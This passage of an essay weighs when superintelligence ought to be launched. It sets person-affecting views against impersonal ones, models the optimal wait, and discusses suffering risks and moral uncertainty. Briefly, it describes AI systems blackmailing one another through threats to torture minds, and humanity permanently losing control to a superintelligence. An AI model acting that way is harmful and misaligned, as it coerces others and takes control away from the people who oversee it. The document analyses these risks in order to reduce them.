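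Bostrom notes that the risk in his formulas could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Critics used this to argue that, in the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as killing 97% of people, chosen at random, so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would call that lottery monstrous. The critics add that extinction is even worse, because the lottery would leave survivors who could have children.

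Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. The first difference is smaller than it sounds, because a launch would also be a deliberate act by people who knew the risk. Inequality is a real objection to the lottery, but equal treatment is a strange reason to prefer extinction. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would find the chance of extinction worse and so accept less risk.

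### What people want besides a long life

Häggström also objects that Bostrom considers little besides the well-being of people now alive. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they were ill or had thought about it longer. But he is right that a planner who overrode their answer would be imposing an enormous risk on them against their will.

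He accuses Bostrom of preparing a *motte-and-bailey* defence, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that people should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that Bostrom has only worked out what one moral view implies. Bostrom said, in reply to similar criticism from others, that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex view, and he had examined the impersonal view in earlier papers.

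This is a fair defence of the calculations, since his subtitle limits them to "Existing People". It works less well for the surgery comparison, because he calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count.

Bostrom expects people's wishes for their families to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. That covers only relatives who are already alive. People also hope to have grandchildren one day, and want their work, language or country to outlast them. Extinction would destroy all of this, while ordinary deaths leave most of it intact. People now alive have these wishes, so even a person-affecting view should include them if it counts what people want as well as how long and how well they live.

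The models also omit fates worse than death, because failure is scored as death. If people lived for centuries in comfort but permanently lost control of their future, this would count as a success in Bostrom's formulas unless someone lowered the quality-of-life value to reflect the loss.

Superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. Bostrom calculates that if other medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait for a safer launch than die in ten years at present rates. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change the best launch date by decades. He has since said that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this kind of medicine, which he considers another reason to pause late rather than early.

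Even a modest concern for humanity's survival would lengthen the wait considerably. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50% and *r* is 0.1. If people now alive were willing to give up a tenth of their average life expectancy to make extinction less likely, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 7%.

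## How future generations and the risk of vast suffering change the balance

A failed launch would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation from existing. People who hold an impersonal view consider the second loss far larger, so they should accept much less risk than people who count only the living. They also have to consider futures in which enormous numbers of minds exist and suffer, which could be worse than extinction.

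### Why safety matters more than speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the idea that a very advanced civilisation could support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay in settling it means some of those lives never happen. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay prevents 10¹⁴ potential lives, about 12,000 times the number of people now alive.

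Bostrom still concludes that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should put safety before haste, because extinction would lose the whole future and not just the small part lost to a delay. If the universe can support life for another billion years, a year's delay loses at most a billionth of the future's value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds a hundredth of that value, so it is worth a delay of ten million years.

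Delay has another drawback, however. While people wait to launch superintelligence, a nuclear war or an engineered disease could destroy humanity, and an aligned superintelligence might have prevented it. Bostrom left the question of the best launch date on an impersonal view for later work, but a simple model gives a rough answer. In this model, only humanity's long-term survival matters, a successful launch secures it for good, and a failed launch ends it.

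Let *b* be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. As before, the launch risk *p* starts at *p*₀ and falls at a relative rate *r*. Humanity has to last *t* years until the launch and then survive it, which has a probability of

e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*)

Waiting a little longer, *dt*, lowers the launch risk by *rp* × *dt*. It also brings a *b* × *dt* chance of extinction before the launch, which would forfeit the 1 − *p* chance of success. The best time to launch is when these are equal:

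*rp* = *b*(1 − *p*)

*p* = *b* / (*b* + *r*)

If *b* is 0.1% and *r* is 0.1, a fall of a little under 10% a year, launching is best once the risk reaches 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*b* + *r*) / *b*] = 10 × ln(50.5) ≈ 39 years

compared with 9.5 years when only living people count. Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Yearly risk from other causes | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 50% | Chance that humanity survives |
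|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 62 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17 years | 77% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 170 years | 77% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | None | 50% |

The two moral views differ most in the fourth row, where safety improves by only 1% a year. People who count only the living should favor launching at once, while people who count only survival should favor waiting 170 years.

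Even they should not wait forever, unless the other risks disappear. At a constant 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, humanity would last 1,000 years on average and would certainly die out in the end. But nobody has measured *b*, and it may change while people wait. *b* should also include the chance that a less careful developer launches first, which could make it much larger than 0.1%.

A government that fears its own destruction in a war has a reason to launch AGI earlier than is best for humanity. If it estimates that risk at 1% a year, it will launch when the AI risk falls to 9%, although humanity should wait until it falls to 1%. A new safety technique that cut the AI risk from 20% to 8% could therefore do harm, because the government would launch at once. Without the technique, it would have waited several more years, and others might have persuaded it to wait longer.

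### Fates worse than extinction

In the model, extinction is the worst possible result. Sotala and Gloor disagree, and first point out that some people prefer death to the lives they have. In a study of hospital patients with serious illnesses, most considered being incontinent, bedridden or dependent on a feeding tube worse than death. A whole civilisation could be in a comparable state.

Suffering could reach the vast scale of an s-risk even if most people were happy. If 10¹⁵ minds existed and one in a thousand lived in torment, a trillion would be suffering, several times the number of humans who have ever lived.

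The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of some large project, suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, and suffering that happens without anyone's involvement. A superintelligence could cause a great deal of the first kind. Pain is an effective way to guide an animal's behaviour, so a machine that builds millions of worker programs might give them something like pain if this made them more useful. It might also simulate human societies in such detail that the simulated people were conscious, and delete them when it had learned enough. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". Deliberate cruelty is possible too, for example if one AI system threatened to torture minds to blackmail another that cared about them.

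Sotala and Gloor also fear that a superintelligence whose goals are almost right could turn out worse than one whose alignment failed completely. A machine without human values would have no special reason to fill the universe with minds that can enjoy life or suffer, but a machine with nearly human values might do so, and a single error in its goals could then affect all of them. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams. A machine that gave too much weight to a value like that might allow suffering it could easily prevent.

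On the other hand, vast suffering could also arise without superintelligence. In an economy of digital workers, anxious minds might be more productive than happy ones, and competition would then favour owners who copied the anxious ones. Farmers and slaughterhouses killed about 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Many of the animals had lived in terrible conditions because that was the cheapest way to produce meat, not because anyone wanted them to suffer. A superintelligence that cared about suffering and was powerful enough to enforce rules everywhere could stop such practices.

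Sotala and Gloor make a good case that s-risks are possible but don't estimate how likely they are. Nobody knows whether software can suffer. Many people want to create happiness and very few want suffering for its own sake, so a rich civilisation might contain more happiness than misery even if it is badly run.

How much a small s-risk matters depends on how we weigh suffering against happiness. Score a flourishing future as 1, extinction as 0 and a future of vast suffering as −*w*. Suppose a launch has an 80% chance of the first, a 19% chance of the second and a 1% chance of the third:

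0.80 − 0.01*w*

Now suppose that more alignment work would raise the chance of flourishing to 88% and lower the chance of extinction to 10%, but that a few near misses would raise the chance of vast suffering to 2%:

0.88 − 0.02*w*

A classical utilitarian, who sets *w* at 1, should welcome this work. Anyone who sets *w* above 8 should oppose it, even though it cuts the total chance of extinction or vast suffering from 20% to 12%. For anyone who sets *w* above 80, even the original launch is worse than extinction, though it might still be better than no launch, because a future without superintelligence could also contain vast suffering. People who think no amount of happiness can make up for torture should choose whichever option makes torture least likely.

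### Why survival may not bring the best outcome

Humanity could avoid both extinction and mass suffering and still miss most of what it might have achieved. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace, are free to do almost anything that harms nobody, and protect the natural world. They argue that this future could have serious flaws that its inhabitants never notice.

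For example, people might own digital minds and treat them far worse than necessary. If people gave those minds the vote instead, the digital population could grow until it controlled society, and whatever is valuable about human ways of life might disappear. People might design their descendants to feel constant bliss, which would waste the future if friendship and knowledge matter for their own sake. If only conscious experience matters, choosing not to do this would be just as wasteful. The first people to reach other star systems might claim nearly everything for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most societies since the invention of farming have permitted slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, often without recognizing them as wrong.

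They illustrate the danger by treating the future's value as a product of several factors. Suppose there are five, each with a score between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on all of them is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If one score drops to 0.1, the total falls to 0.07, even though the average score is still 0.74. If every score is random and independent, the expected total is only

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03

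The best one in a thousand of these futures would be worth about 0.48.

This model may make the best outcomes look rarer than they are. The factors probably aren't independent, because a society that reasons well about one moral question is likely to reason well about others. If one common cause gave all five factors the same random score, the expected total would be 1/6, more than five times as high as if the factors were independent. Some flaws may also add to one another instead of multiplying, in which case a single mistake could not ruin everything.

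People can also aim at a good future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to building aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. But people can aim at the best future only if they find out what it is and want to bring it about.

If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, preventing catastrophe may be less urgent than improving the futures in which people survive. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and surviving futures achieve on average 10% of the possible value. The expected value is then 8% of the best possible. Raising the chance of survival to 90% would bring it to 9%, while raising the average value of surviving futures to 20% would bring it to 16%. This comparison leaves out which improvement is easier to make, and the fact that a society that has died out can't correct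 its mistakes.

### Possible people, tiny chances and those dying now

Many people see nothing wrong with not creating happy people. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Someone who agrees would rather help a million people in pain than create ten million happy ones. They can still oppose extinction because it kills the living, but the billions who would never be born give them no further reason to. They may also fear s-risks, since the minds that suffer would exist and be harmed.

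This neutrality is hard to state consistently. Suppose parents could have a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better one. If creating the child is exactly as good as not creating it in both cases, the two lives must be equally good, but one is better. Some philosophers avoid the problem by holding that a new life is neutral at best, and only if it contains no suffering or frustrated wishes. By that standard, nearly every birth makes the world worse, which few people would accept.

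Others distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous value. Bostrom once concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. With 10¹⁶ possible future lives, the arithmetic is simple:

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

Häggström wrote in 2016 that the thought of politicians taking this literally made him extremely uneasy. Moorhouse and MacAskill give another example. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They admit that this seems fanatical. An upper limit on the value of a future avoids that result, but they find that most versions of such a limit have other strange consequences.

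The case for delaying superintelligence also holds with far smaller numbers. In the earlier model, waiting 39 years instead of 9.5 raises the chance of survival from 80% to 95%. At the present death rate, about 1.8 billion more people would die before the launch. If the future holds only 100 billion further lives, roughly as many as there have been so far, the higher chance of survival adds 15 billion lives in expectation. Someone who counts future lives equally with present ones could therefore prefer to wait, even if they reject every argument about distant galaxies.

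The larger numbers also depend on humanity becoming much safer. Suppose it faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, for ever. It can then expect to survive four more centuries, because

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

Removing this century's risk entirely would raise the total to five centuries, a gain of one century, not millions of years. People who expect an aligned superintelligence to end most other risks can reply that the danger would be temporary, but their argument for caution then depends on being very optimistic about what superintelligence could do.

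The deaths during a delay still matter. At the present rate, about 2.4 billion people would die during a 39-year wait, and most of them are already alive. A patient who dies the year before a cure loses everything, even if 10¹⁶ possible lives are also at stake. Those who favour waiting therefore have a strong reason to support ordinary medicine in the meantime.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

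Someone who is unsure between moral views might multiply each option's value on each view by their credence in that view, then add the results. Moorhouse and MacAskill show why this is harder than it sounds. They consider three views and score the same outcomes on each:

| Outcome | Value has no limit | Both good and bad have limits | Only good has a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
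| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. If we give the three views equal credence, the cautious plan scores 0.53 and the ambitious plan scores about −333.

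But a score of 1 in one column may not represent the same amount of value as a 1 in another. Moorhouse and MacAskill try other ways of putting the views on a common scale. One makes the two plans almost equal, and another makes the ambitious plan far better. They draw no firm conclusion about which plan to choose.

The launch date raises the same problem. If we simply count lives, even a 1% credence in the impersonal view gives 10¹⁶ future lives a weight of 10¹⁴, compared with about eight billion living people. A view that someone barely believes would then settle the matter. A more even compromise is to score each date by how close it comes to the best result on each view:

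| Wait before launch | Share of the best average lifespan for people now alive | Share of the best chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 years | 100% | 84% |
| 15 years | 96% | 92% |
| 39 years | 61% | 100% |

If both views get equal weight, the best wait is about 15 years, with a launch risk of about 11%. Using this method is also a choice, and someone who thinks extinction is uniquely terrible will want to wait longer. But the result shows that people can sometimes gain a good deal on one view while giving up little on another.

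Some decisions are easier because they help on both views. If safety research made the launch risk fall twice as fast, with *r* at 0.2, the best wait for people now alive would drop from 9.5 years to under 8, and the best wait for survival would drop from 39 years to 23. In both cases, the risk at launch would roughly halve.

Sotala and Gloor likewise recommend looking for measures that reduce the risk of either extinction or vast suffering without increasing the other risk. One such measure is a fallback goal, a simple and modest aim that an AI system would adopt if its main goal failed certain safety checks. Developers would have to choose this goal carefully, because if it were to reduce suffering, a rival system could control the AI by threatening to create suffering.
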